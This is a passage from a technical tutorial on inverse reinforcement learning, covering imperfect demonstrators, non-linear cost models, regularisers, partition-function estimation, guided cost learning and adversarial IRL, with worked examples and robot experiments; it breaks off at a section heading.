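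Suppose a person gives weight $1/(1+t)$ to a reward $t$ steps away. She can accept an offer that brings a reward $x$ after one step and $y$ after two, or decline and get nothing. She accepts half the time, so the offer must be worth zero to her: $x/2 + y/3 = 0$. Both $x = 6, y = -9$ and $x = -6, y = 9$ fit her choices. One step earlier, when the weights were $1/3$ and $1/4$, the offer was worth $-0.25$ in the first case, so her best plan was to decline, and $+0.25$ in the second, so her best plan was to accept. This difference could not arise with exponential discounting, because moving one step back would multiply the offer's value by $\gamma$ and leave it at zero.

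### Demonstrators who are known to be imperfect

The equations for a noisy demonstrator are only as accurate as the assumed link between how often an action is taken and its value. An alternative is to loosen the inequalities for an optimal demonstrator. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for a group of demonstrators, none of whom need be optimal. Each has a given upper limit $\epsilon$ on how far it falls short of the best possible performance. The average of the shortfalls $e(s,a)$ over the actions that the demonstrator takes, with later actions counting for less, must be at most $\epsilon$. The feasible reward set contains every reward that satisfies this condition for every demonstrator.

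Each new demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if the newcomer performs well enough and spends enough time on new combinations of state and action. If the earlier demonstrators covered 20 combinations and the newcomer spends 30% of its discounted time on others, this guarantee requires the newcomer's $\epsilon$ to be below $0.3/20 = 0.015$, on a scale where the rewards for all combinations are non-negative and add up to 1.

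Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues also bound how badly the truly optimal policy can do under any reward left in the set. One bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves nearly optimally. Another can be small even if no mixture does, provided the demonstrators are varied enough that every badly wrong reward would make at least one of them worse than its declared limit. Two standard methods, one based on maximum entropy and the other on ranking the demonstrators, can do much worse. The group constructs cases in which the first bound is arbitrarily small while the error of either method stays above a fixed level.

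At best, however, the method recovers the set of rewards that an optimal demonstrator's behaviour would have left possible. This set always includes a constant reward, because every behaviour is optimal under it. The user therefore needs another rule for choosing a reward from the set. She must also know in advance the limits $\epsilon$ on how far the demonstrators fall short of optimal. This is reasonable for a factory that tests its robot operators, but harder to justify when the demonstrators are people whose objectives nobody knows, because how far they fall short depends on the reward that the observer is trying to find.

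## Non-linear costs: what flexibility gains and what it leaves open

An observer has only a limited number of demonstrations, so the cost she infers depends heavily on which costs she considers. For a long time most researchers considered only linear costs. Neural networks can now represent almost any cost, which avoids the error of assuming a linear cost when the true one is non-linear, but many different costs may then fit the same demonstrations.

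### What a linear model learns

Let $f(\xi)$ be the feature totals of a trajectory and let its cost be $\theta \cdot f(\xi)$. If the demonstrations have average totals $\bar f$, their average log-likelihood is

$$L(\theta) = -\theta \cdot \bar f - \log Z(\theta).$$

The derivative of $\log Z$ is minus the average totals that the model predicts, so

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[f(\xi)] - \bar f.$$

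The fit is best when the two averages are equal. For example, if the model's drivers turn left more often than the real ones, raising the cost of left turns improves the fit.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 totals, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the real one, against 72% for a model based on travel time alone. The drivers' records affect the fitted weights only through the averages of these 22 totals. The model must assign the same cost to two routes with the same totals, even if drivers avoid one of them because of its potholes.

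The choice of features therefore determines much of the objective before anyone looks at the data. Suppose the demonstrator who picks two letters produces AB eight times, AA once, BA once and BB never in ten demonstrations. (With the costs given earlier, ten demonstrations would include no BB 68% of the time.) If the observer's only feature is the number of Bs, she has to match an average of 0.9 Bs per demonstration. The fitted model does this by picking B 45% of the time at each step, which makes AA the most likely outcome and gives AB a probability of only 25%.

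### Letting features combine freely

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. In 2011, this gave inverse reinforcement learning a way to fit non-linear rewards to imperfect demonstrations. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, measured the similarity of two states with feature values $x$ and $x'$ by

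$$k(x,x') = \beta \exp\Big(-\tfrac12 \sum_k \lambda_k (x_k - x'_k)^2\Big).$$

The algorithm learns the weights $\lambda_k$ together with the rewards. A feature with a weight near zero has almost no effect, and states with the same values for the heavily weighted features get similar rewards. The observer must still supply the features but no longer needs to know how they combine.

The main test of the Gaussian process method was a 32 by 32 grid with coloured objects scattered over it. The reward was positive near objects of both the first and second colours, negative near the first colour alone, and zero elsewhere. No weighted sum of "near the first colour" and "near the second colour" gives this pattern, because the second colour would need a positive weight near the first colour and none elsewhere. With 16 or more example paths of eight steps each, the Gaussian process found rewards that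 led to behaviour as good as the true reward did. These rewards also worked well on new grids with the objects in other places.

In a simulated highway task, the demonstrator drove fast except near police vehicles. With discrete features, the Gaussian process was only slightly better than earlier methods on the training roads, but much better on new ones. The earlier methods had found rewards that fitted the training roads without capturing the demonstrator's actual objective.

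Levine and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that are hard for linear methods, and they expected linear methods to do about as well when someone already knows the right features. Levine and Koltun's follow-up, *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012), supports this. On a navigation task with 25 well-suited features, the linear model needed fewer demonstrations than the non-linear one. On a robot arm task with only the position of the arm's tip as features, only the non-linear model, a Gaussian process, learned the reward. Levine and Koltun noted that their non-linear method still relies on its features to extend the reward to places the demonstrations never reached.

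Neural networks can represent a cost without hand-made features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the weighted sum of features with a network. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) trained networks on the raw state of simulated and real robots. They fitted their largest network, which had about 16,000 parameters, to 20 demonstrations of an arm inserting a peg into a hole.

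Maximum likelihood works much as before, except that the derivatives of the cost with respect to the network's parameters replace the feature totals. The best fit matches the averages of these derivatives. Nobody chose them, and they change with the parameters, so it is hard to tell what they mean. Gleave and Toyer point out that the method loses its original maximum-entropy justification when the reward is non-linear, although it still seems to work well in practice.

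Training a network may also get stuck before it reaches the best fit. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) studies this problem for two-layer networks. However, reaching the best fit only helps if that fit resembles the demonstrator's objective.

### The best fit is a record of frequencies

Suppose that training works perfectly and that the cost can be any function of the whole trajectory. Let $\hat p(\xi)$ be the fraction of the demonstrations that followed trajectory $\xi$. The average log-likelihood is then

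$$\sum_\xi \hat p(\xi) \log P(\xi),$$

and it is highest when the model's probabilities $P$ equal the recorded fractions $\hat p$. Since $P(\xi) = e^{-C(\xi)}/Z$ in a deterministic environment, the best-fitting cost is

$$C(\xi) = -\log \hat p(\xi) + \text{constant}.$$

Density estimation is the task of working out from a sample how likely each outcome is. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) makes explicit the link between this task and learning a cost. The learned cost is optimal when $e^{-C}/Z$ equals the distribution that the demonstrations came from. This would be useful with unlimited data, because the frequencies would be exact, but a cost learned from ten demonstrations restates those ten observations.

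The table compares three costs fitted to the same ten demonstrations, each shifted so that AB costs 0. The first depends only on the number of Bs. The second gives each letter its own cost at each step, and the third can be any function of the pair.

| Picks | Times recorded | True cost | Number of Bs | Letter and step | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AA | 1 | 2 | −0.20 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
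| BA | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3.58 | 2.08 |
| BB | 0 | 3 | 0.20 | 2.20 | No upper limit |

The unrestricted cost is close to the truth for the pairs that the demonstrator picked. This is partly luck, because with seven ABs and two AAs, the estimated cost of AA would have been 1.25. The cost of BB has no best value, even though its true cost is only one unit more than that of AA. Raising it always improves the fit a little, because it moves probability to pairs that the demonstrator did pick.

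Longer tasks make this much worse. With ten actions and twenty steps, a million demonstrations cover at most one in $10^{14}$ of the possible action sequences. If no two demonstrations are identical, every recorded trajectory gets the same cost and every other trajectory gets an unlimited one. A journey that differs from a recorded one by a single lane change then gets the same cost as a crash. An agent that minimises this cost can only repeat recorded trajectories.

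Costs that add up over steps do better because they can recombine parts of different demonstrations. In the table, the cost by letter and step gives BB a finite value even though BB was never demonstrated. That value depends on the assumption that the two picks do not interact, which is false here. The fitted model gives BB a probability of 8% and BA a probability of 2%, but the true probabilities are 4% and 10%.

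Step-by-step costs are also hard to infer from limited data in large environments. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) proved that if $c(s,a)$ can be any function of state and action, without further restrictions, an agent trained on the inferred cost visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the demonstrator did. If the observer estimates those visits from a few recordings, most pairs have a count of zero, and the agent must never visit them.

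### Regularisers settle what the data do not

The usual remedy is a regulariser, a term added to the fit that penalises some costs more than others regardless of the demonstrations. One simple regulariser has the same effect as adding $\varepsilon$ imaginary demonstrations of every possible trajectory. In the two-letter example, BB has a cost of 2.20 when $\varepsilon = 1$, 2.83 when $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 4.39 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The cost of AA rises only from 1.50 to 2.00 as $\varepsilon$ falls from 1 to 0.1. The demonstrations limit the cost of trajectories the demonstrator took, but the observer's choice of $\varepsilon$ almost entirely determines the cost of the others.

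Ho and Ermon showed in general what a regulariser does to the resulting behaviour. Let $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ visits each combination of state and action, and $\rho_E$ the same for the demonstrator. If $\psi$ is the (convex) regulariser and $H$ the causal entropy, an agent trained on the recovered cost follows the policy

$$\arg\min_\pi \; -H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E).$$

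The convex conjugate $\psi^*$ of the regulariser $\psi$ measures how far the agent's visits are from the demonstrator's, so choosing a regulariser means choosing which differences from the demonstrator matter. Restricting the cost to be linear is also a choice of regulariser, one that is zero for every weighted sum of the features (within a limit on the weights) and infinite for every other cost. An observer who chooses a different regulariser instead of features is therefore still making assumptions about the objective.

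The choice of regulariser sometimes determines the recovered reward entirely. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) revisit Ng and Russell's method, which penalises rewards in proportion to their total size. They prove that if the penalty's weight exceeds a certain threshold, the recovered reward is zero everywhere. They suggest a weight just below the threshold, which gives the simplest non-trivial reward. In a test on a grid of 256 squares, with the full optimal policy as data, the best action under the recovered reward agreed with the true one in 94% of squares. The penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states, which suits a demonstrator with one or two goals but not one with many small concerns.

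Some researchers average over all the rewards that fit the data instead of picking one. This requires a prior, a statement of how plausible each reward was before seeing the data. However, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that even the most popular prior in the literature is biased.

Where possible, it is better to collect demonstrations that the competing rewards would explain differently. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the algorithm choose how the environment responds to actions in the next demonstration, to reduce its uncertainty about the reward. This greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed to infer a reward that also works in other environments. The method requires a demonstrator willing to perform in environments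 the observer chooses.

### Two regularisers and the people they would misread

For the networks in *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn and colleagues wanted regularisers that say something about the task. Penalising large parameters, as earlier work had done, is often too weak for a network, because different parameters can have very different effects on the cost. They used two penalties on how the cost $c(x_t)$ changes along a trajectory. One favours a cost that changes at a steady rate:

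$$g_{\text{lcr}}(\xi) = \sum_t \big[(c(x_{t+1}) - c(x_t)) - (c(x_t) - c(x_{t-1}))\big]^2.$$

They applied it to the demonstrations and to the comparison trajectories. It removes rapid wobbles, which are often a sign of overfitting.

A driver may not mind where she waits at a red light as long as she stays behind the stop line. At four successive positions, the last of them over the line, her costs might be 0, 0, 0 and 10. The jump incurs a penalty of 100. A cost that climbs evenly from 0 to 10 over the same positions incurs none, so the penalty biases the fit towards the cost of a driver who dislikes getting close to the line. A car that minimised the fitted cost might stop well short of the line.

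The other penalty applies only to the demonstrations and is meant to make the cost fall from each step to the next:

$$g_{\text{mono}}(\xi) = \sum_t \big[\max(0,\; c(x_t) - c(x_{t-1}) - 1)\big]^2.$$

As printed, the formula penalises only cost increases of more than 1, which is weaker than requiring the strict decrease the paper describes. With $+1$ in place of $-1$, it would penalise any step on which the cost fell by less than 1. The penalty is based on the idea that someone trying to reach a goal usually gets steadily closer to it, though Finn and colleagues acknowledge that this does not always hold.

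It fails when someone tidies a wardrobe by first emptying it onto the bed. If she minds the mess, her costs might run 4, 6, 8, 4, 0, and even the printed formula penalises both increases. Costs of 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 avoid the penalty, but with them a heap of clothes on the bed has a lower cost than an untidy wardrobe. These costs measure the work remaining, so they are useful for guiding a robot through the whole job. But a robot following them would still empty the wardrobe if it knew it would have to stop halfway, even though the owner would rather it had not started.

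In simulation, Finn and colleagues tested the effect of removing each penalty in turn on four versions of a reaching task and a peg-insertion task. The steady-rate penalty improved the results in all four, and without it the arm failed to insert the peg. The falling-cost penalty helped in three. Both assumptions are reasonable for these tasks, which have a single goal and fairly direct routes to it.

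### How well flexible rewards generalise now

In work from 2025 and 2026, flexible rewards generalise much further than this, mostly with stronger assumptions or other kinds of data. In a maze experiment in *TW-CRL* (2025), every demonstration had its goal in the same grid cell, and the learner then trained and was tested with goals anywhere in the maze. Its average return fell only from 253 to 221, while that of Ho and Ermon's method fell from 159 to 55. *GRACE* (2025) uses a language model to write the reward as a computer program. On all 20 tasks in BabyAI, a simulated household-style test, the programs gave every state from the demonstrations a higher value than every negative example, although many different rewards would pass the same test.

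The strongest result comes from robotics. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a reward model on more than a million trajectories from people and 21 kinds of robot. The model takes a video and a written instruction, and estimates how much of the task is complete at each frame. On recordings from six new scenes at three institutions, its rewards ordered frames 14% better on average than the best earlier models, and it was 32% better at telling successful attempts from poor ones. Robots that learned using it succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best alternative.

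*Robometer* sets the progress at frame $t$ of a successful $T$-frame demonstration to $t/T$ in its training data, rather than inferring a cost from a model of how demonstrators choose. If the cost is the share of the task that remains, $1 - t/T$, it falls by the same amount at every frame and incurs neither of the 2016 penalties in *Guided Cost Learning* as printed. Steady progress, a mild preference in that paper, is now the definition of the objective, so the heap of clothes on the bed counts as a half-finished job.

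The result also depended on more than demonstrations. The training data include many failed attempts, and the model learns to pick the better of two videos. This gives it evidence about bad behaviour, which an observer with only successful demonstrations lacks. The researchers also play parts of successful videos backwards as examples of lost progress. The trained model is very good at judging whether a robot is following the instruction, but it reveals little about what a particular demonstrator cares about. Careful and hasty demonstrators who finish the job get the same labels, from 0 to 1.

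Accuracy also varies considerably between settings. *RoboReward* (2026) tested how accurately 22 models rate robot videos on a five-point scale. The best model, which was trained for this task, was off by 0.67 points on average. OpenAI's GPT-5 was off by 0.81 overall but by only 0.31 on one group of videos.

The label $t/T$ also creates a problem for testing. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that if every test video shows steady success, nobody can tell whether a model recognises progress or just the passage of time. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, therefore collected 3,156 recordings of two robot tasks, with labels for mistakes such as dropped objects and empty grasps. In their training data, progress falls during a mistake and rises again afterwards. Their model estimated progress on these tasks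 more accurately than the best earlier one. But the labels mark only when a mistake happens. A fixed rule, the same for a fumbled grip as for a dropped bottle of medicine, sets how far progress falls and never lets it fall faster than it was rising just before.

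## The sampler: how comparison behaviour shapes the recovered cost

Fitting a cost by maximum likelihood means comparing the demonstrations with everything else the demonstrator could have done. This comparison enters through the normalising constant $Z$. In most realistic problems, an observer can only estimate $Z$ from sampled trajectories, so the sampler, the process that generates them, affects the recovered cost.

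### Estimating a sum that nobody can compute

In their work on taxi drivers, Ziebart and colleagues could compute $Z$ exactly with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the task and handles each state once, however many routes pass through it. This fails for a robot arm. In one of the experiments below, 32 numbers describe the arm's state, and allowing just ten values for each would give $10^{32}$ states. Dynamic programming also needs the transition probabilities, and nobody has equations for how a particular plate slides against a particular rack. If the cost depends on history, the algorithm also can't merge routes that reach the same state, because their costs from there on may differ.

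Sampling avoids all of these problems. Suppose a sampler produces trajectory $\xi$ with probability $q(\xi)$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns the sum into an average:

$$Z = \sum_\xi q(\xi)\,\frac{e^{-C(\xi)}}{q(\xi)} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{e^{-C(\xi)}}{q(\xi)}\right].$$

This is importance sampling. Dividing by $q$ corrects for the sampler's habits, so a trajectory that turns up twice as often counts half as much each time. With $N$ demonstrations $\xi_i$ and $M$ samples $\xi_j$, the average log-likelihood becomes

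$$\hat L(\theta) = -\frac1N\sum_i C_\theta(\xi_i) - \log \frac1M\sum_j w_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{-C_\theta(\xi_j)}}{q(\xi_j)},$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla \hat L = -\frac1N\sum_i \nabla C_\theta(\xi_i) + \sum_j \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}\,\nabla C_\theta(\xi_j).$$

A step along this gradient lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of each sample in proportion to its weight. The largest weights go to trajectories that currently have a low cost but that the sampler rarely produces.

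In the two-letter example, a sampler that picks each pair a quarter of the time gives AB a weight of 4, AA and BA 0.54 each, and BB 0.20. The average weight is 1.320, which equals $Z$. But an estimate from ten samples typically misses by about 0.5, because it depends mostly on how many of them are AB. The ideal sampler has $q(\xi) = e^{-C(\xi)}/Z$. Every weight then equals $Z$, so one sample is enough. Building this sampler, though, requires knowing the cost that the observer is trying to find.

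The likelihood uses the logarithm of the estimate of $Z$, and taking the logarithm adds a small bias. *DISA* (2026), a paper on training language models, proves that the estimate is right on average but its logarithm is too low. The shortfall is roughly the squared ratio of the weights' standard deviation to their mean, divided by twice the number of samples. With ten samples from the uniform sampler above, this comes to 0.07. How many samples an accurate estimate needs depends on how well the sampler covers the trajectories that contribute most to $Z$, as *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (2026) shows in general.

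### Trajectories that the sampler never produces

The proof in *DISA* assumes that the sampler can produce every trajectory that contributes to $Z$. If the sampler instead produces AB, AA and BA a third of the time each, and never BB, the estimate converges to $1 + 0.135 + 0.135 = 1.271$ instead of 1.320 as the observer draws more samples.

A 4% error in $Z$ can seriously affect the recovered cost. The ten demonstrations in the earlier example did not include BB either, so the cost of BB appears nowhere in $\hat L$. It therefore receives no gradient and can take any value. With the exact $Z$, raising the cost of BB always improved the fit slightly, so an agent that minimised the fitted cost would have avoided BB. With the approximate $Z$, the cost of BB could just as well be −5, and an agent following the maximum-entropy model would then pick BB 99% of the time. A neural network will give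 BB some cost as a by-product of fitting the other pairs, and that cost may be sensible, but the fit does not test it.

It is also a problem if the sampler never produces a behaviour that the demonstrator picks. Suppose the demonstrator picks BB in an eleventh demonstration and the sampler still never does. Lowering the cost of BB then raises the likelihood of that demonstration without changing the estimate of $Z$, so the fit improves without limit as the cost of BB falls towards minus infinity.

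### Guided cost learning

Earlier sampling methods used a fixed sampler. One, relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, sampled uniformly, and another stayed close to the demonstrations. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn and colleagues instead improved the sampler and the cost together. Their sampler is the controller of the robot itself, and the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The robot runs its current controller a few times (five in the simulations). The first controller is either random or a rough imitation of the demonstrations.
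2. The algorithm adds the new trajectories to a pool of all those recorded so far.
3. It updates the cost along the gradient above, using small random batches of demonstrations and pooled trajectories.
4. It adjusts the controller to do somewhat better under the new cost.

In the fourth step, the controller minimises its expected cost minus its entropy. Write $P(\xi) = e^{-C(\xi)}/Z$ for the distribution that the current cost implies. Then

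$$\mathbb{E}_q[C(\xi)] - H(q) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, P) - \log Z,$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are equal. The best controller therefore has $q = P$, which makes it the ideal sampler for the current cost. The algorithm limits how far the controller may move in each round, so that it does not overfit to a poor early cost. It also needs no physical model of the task, because it fits a simple linear model of the robot's motion to recent trajectories. Many earlier methods had to solve the entire control problem again for every cost they considered.

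The pool contains trajectories from many controllers, so no single $q$ describes it. For $k$ controllers, Finn and colleagues use the average $\frac1k\sum_\kappa q_\kappa(\xi)$ in the weights. They also add the demonstrations to the samples because they found that, without them, the objective frequently became unbounded with small batches. Once a demonstration is among the samples, lowering its cost also raises the estimate of $Z$. The demonstration's weight depends on how likely the demonstrator was to produce it, which is unknown, so they approximate the distribution of demonstrations with a single Gaussian.

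### What happens without the weights

Some earlier work had suggested dropping the importance weights. To test this, Finn and colleagues generated 40 demonstrations from known distributions, in which a simulated point travelled to the origin from four starting positions. Over 100 time steps, the divergence between the learned trajectories and the true distribution was 230.66 with the correct weights and 272.71 with weights from the Gaussian approximation. Finn and colleagues call the better result very close to the truth, although its average of 2.3 per step is not tiny. Two bell curves of equal width have that divergence when their centres are about two standard deviations apart.

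Dropping the weights gave a similar average path but far too much variation around it. Removing the entropy term from the controller's objective also gave a similar average path, but with no variation.

The excess variation comes from fitting without weights. The best fit then satisfies $q(\xi)e^{-C(\xi)} \propto p(\xi)$, where $p$ is the demonstrator's distribution and $q$ is the sampler's, so the learned cost is $-\log p(\xi) + \log q(\xi)$ plus a constant. The $\log q$ term makes whatever the sampler does often look more costly. Suppose the demonstrator's position has variance 1 and the sampler's has variance 2. The unweighted cost then implies behaviour with variance 2, which matches the sampler, so the algorithm can settle there. If the sampler matched the demonstrator exactly, the unweighted cost would be constant, implying that the demonstrator had no preference between trajectories.

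### Two robot tasks

In simulation, guided cost learning generally did better than the two earlier methods, which used fixed samplers, at steering around obstacles, reaching with an arm and inserting a peg. Giving those methods more samples mostly did not help, because all the samples came from the same distribution.

Finn and colleagues then used a real robot for two tasks. In one, it had to put a plate gently into a particular slot of a dish rack. In the other, it had to pour almonds from one cup into another, using a camera to find the target cup. The demonstrators guided the robot's arm by hand. Writing a cost manually had proved difficult, and the one the researchers wrote for the plate task produced a fast, aggressive motion that cracked a plate.

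The plate task succeeded if the plate was unbroken and in the correct slot. The pouring score was the share of 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup.

| Task and form of cost | Relative entropy method | Controller learned with the cost | New controller trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
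| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | not reported |

The "affine" cost, which has no hidden layers, is the squared size of a linear function of the robot's position, speed and camera features, plus a fixed penalty on effort. This cost failed completely at pouring, which is good evidence that the task needed a more flexible cost.

The gap between 84.7% and 34% matters more for anyone who wants to know the objective. The controller that scored 84.7% learned to pour while the algorithm was still adjusting the cost for the new cup position. When the researchers froze the cost and trained another controller on it, about five of the 15 almonds reached the cup on average. They concluded that the cost was "local in nature due to the choice of sampling distribution". It explained the demonstrations near the trajectories that the sampler had produced, but not in very different situations. A new controller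 starts badly and has to learn in regions where the cost may be wrong. Finn and colleagues also suspect that practising in a new position gave the algorithm information about how the task varies that the demonstrations did not contain.

They suggested keeping the controller and discarding the cost. This is fine for a task like pouring almonds, but it gives up on recovering the objective. Newer methods, including *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *rePIRL* (2026), still estimate $Z$ the same way. *rePIRL* learns rewards for the reasoning steps of language models.

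### Estimating Z with a classifier

A generative adversarial network trains two models against each other: a generator that produces artificial examples and a discriminator that estimates the probability that an example is real. In their paper on the connection between these networks and inverse reinforcement learning, Finn and colleagues proved that guided cost learning is such a network. The examples are trajectories, the sampler is the generator, and the cost is part of the discriminator.

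If half the examples are demonstrations and half are samples, the best possible discriminator is $D^*(\xi) = p(\xi)/(p(\xi)+q(\xi))$. The observer can compute $q$, so only $p$ has to be learned. Replacing $p$ by the maximum-entropy model gives

$$D(\xi) = \frac{e^{-C(\xi)}/Z}{e^{-C(\xi)}/Z + q(\xi)}, \qquad \log\frac{D(\xi)}{1-D(\xi)} = -C(\xi) - \log Z - \log q(\xi).$$

This is an ordinary classifier with $-\log Z$ as its constant term. It trains by minimising the usual classification loss,

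$$\ell = \mathbb{E}_p[-\log D(\xi)] + \mathbb{E}_q[-\log(1-D(\xi))].$$

Let $\mu$ be the equal mixture of demonstrations and samples, and $\tilde\mu(\xi) = \tfrac12 e^{-C(\xi)}/Z + \tfrac12 q(\xi)$ the model's estimate of its density. Setting the derivative of $\ell$ with respect to $Z$ to zero gives

$$Z = \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\frac{e^{-C(\xi)}}{\tilde\mu(\xi)}\right],$$

which is the importance-sampling estimate with the demonstrations added to the samples. The derivative with respect to the parameters of the cost is

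$$\nabla \ell = \mathbb{E}_p[\nabla C(\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\frac{e^{-C(\xi)}/Z}{\tilde\mu(\xi)}\,\nabla C(\xi)\right].$$

This is the gradient of guided cost learning, with the sign reversed because the classifier minimises a loss. If the generator's loss is $\mathbb{E}_q[\log(1-D) - \log D]$, substituting $D$ gives $\log Z + \mathbb{E}_q[C] - H(q)$, so the generator has the same objective as the robot's controller.

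The classifier thus estimates $Z$ while learning to tell demonstrations from samples. As before, training can miss errors in the cost of a trajectory that neither the demonstrator nor the sampler produces, because that trajectory is never among the classifier's examples.

### Why an ordinary discriminator leaves no cost behind

Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses a discriminator without this structure, which outputs a probability directly and doesn't use $q$. The table shows the best such discriminator for the two-letter demonstrator against three samplers. The "overdone" sampler picks AB 90% of the time, AA and BA 4% each, and BB 2%.

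| Picks | Output, uniform sampler | Output, overdone sampler | Output, matching sampler | Cost in the structured discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0 |
| AA | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 2 |
| BA | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 2 |
| BB | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 3 |

With the uniform sampler, the outputs rank the pairs correctly. With the overdone sampler, they rank AB last, although it is the demonstrator's favourite, because the sampler must learn to choose it less often. Once the sampler matches the demonstrator, every output is one half, and an agent trained on these outputs would have no reason to prefer any pair. The structured discriminator also outputs one half everywhere then, but its formula includes the known $q$ as a separate part, so it still recovers the cost, which is the same for all three samplers.

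Rawat and Rust also point out that a reward made from the ratio $p/q$ for single steps can fail outside the environment it was trained in. The ratio compares how often the demonstrator and the sampler visit a state, which depends on how the environment responds to actions, so the reward contains features of the training environment.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) tested the structured discriminator for whole trajectories, which until then had been only a theoretical proposal. It did badly on a simulated four-legged "ant", scoring 461 against 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the demonstrator. With 50 demonstrations, a discriminator that judges whole trajectories has only 50 positive examples, so it easily overfits.

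Fu and colleagues therefore judge single steps, with

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi$ is the sampler's policy and $f$ plays the part of the reward. This version scored 1,239 on the ant. The price is that a discriminator limited to single steps cannot represent a cost that depends on earlier ones. Kang also notes that one does not obtain this classifier by reducing the whole-trajectory classifier to a single step, which would require averaging over every history that could lead there. It is a substitute that produces the right gradients.

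At convergence, $D$ is one half and $\pi$ equals the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$, so $f(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$. Under this reward, the demonstrator looks like someone who ignores the future. An agent that maximises it (with the entropy bonus) reproduces the demonstrator's choices in every state, even in an environment where those choices have different consequences. Kang observes that an economist could estimate this reward directly from how often the demonstrator takes each action.

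To recover something more useful, Fu and colleagues split $f$ into a reward that depends on the state alone and a shaping term, which can absorb changes that do not affect behaviour:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Suppose the true reward $r(s)$ also depends only on the state, and each action has a single possible outcome. Then $\log \pi_E(a \mid s) = r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, where $V$ is the demonstrator's value. Write $\Delta = h - V$ for the error in the shaping term. Setting $f$ equal to $\log \pi_E$ gives

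$$g(s) - r(s) = \Delta(s) - \gamma\Delta(s')$$

for every possible transition. The left-hand side does not depend on $s'$, so all the states that the agent can reach in one step from $s$ must have the same $\Delta$. If such overlaps connect all the states, $\Delta$ is a constant, and $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant. Fu and colleagues call this the decomposability condition.

Kang shows what goes wrong without each assumption:

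- **The reward depends on actions.** If $g$ may depend on actions too, any shaping term fits again. If $g$ may not, it cannot represent the reward. The cat that seems to care about the flap itself is such a case.
- **The states do not connect.** In the world of mornings and evenings, no state leads to both a morning and an evening. The value of $\Delta$ can therefore differ between mornings and evenings.
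- **The environment is random.** The formula for $f$ contains the next state that actually occurred, but $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$ doesn't depend on it, so the two may never be equal. A variant from 2024 uses the expected value of $h(s')$ instead, which makes equality possible. Recovering the reward still requires sufficiently varied transitions.
- **Training stops early.** If the sampler has not matched the demonstrator, $f$ partly reflects the sampler's mistakes.

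Researchers disagree about the right condition on the environment. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls decomposability too restrictive and hard to verify. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it sometimes too weak, because in some theoretical cases the environment is decomposable but the method still does not recover the reward. Both papers instead propose conditions on the rank of a transition matrix.

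Fu and colleagues' experiments mostly met the assumptions, and restricting the reward to states made a large difference. In random problems with 16 states and four actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant. When the transitions changed, the version whose reward could also depend on actions did only slightly better than acting at random. In a maze whose opening moved from the left to the right between training and testing, new agents consistently reached the goal only with the state-only reward.

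In the hardest test, two of the ant's legs were disabled. A new agent trained on the state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled, scoring 130. A policy copied from GAIL scored −59, and an agent trained on the true reward scored 315. Restricting the reward to states can also hurt ordinary imitation. On a simulated running robot, the state-only version scored 892, while the version that allowed actions scored 1,840.

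### Can a new agent learn from the recovered reward?

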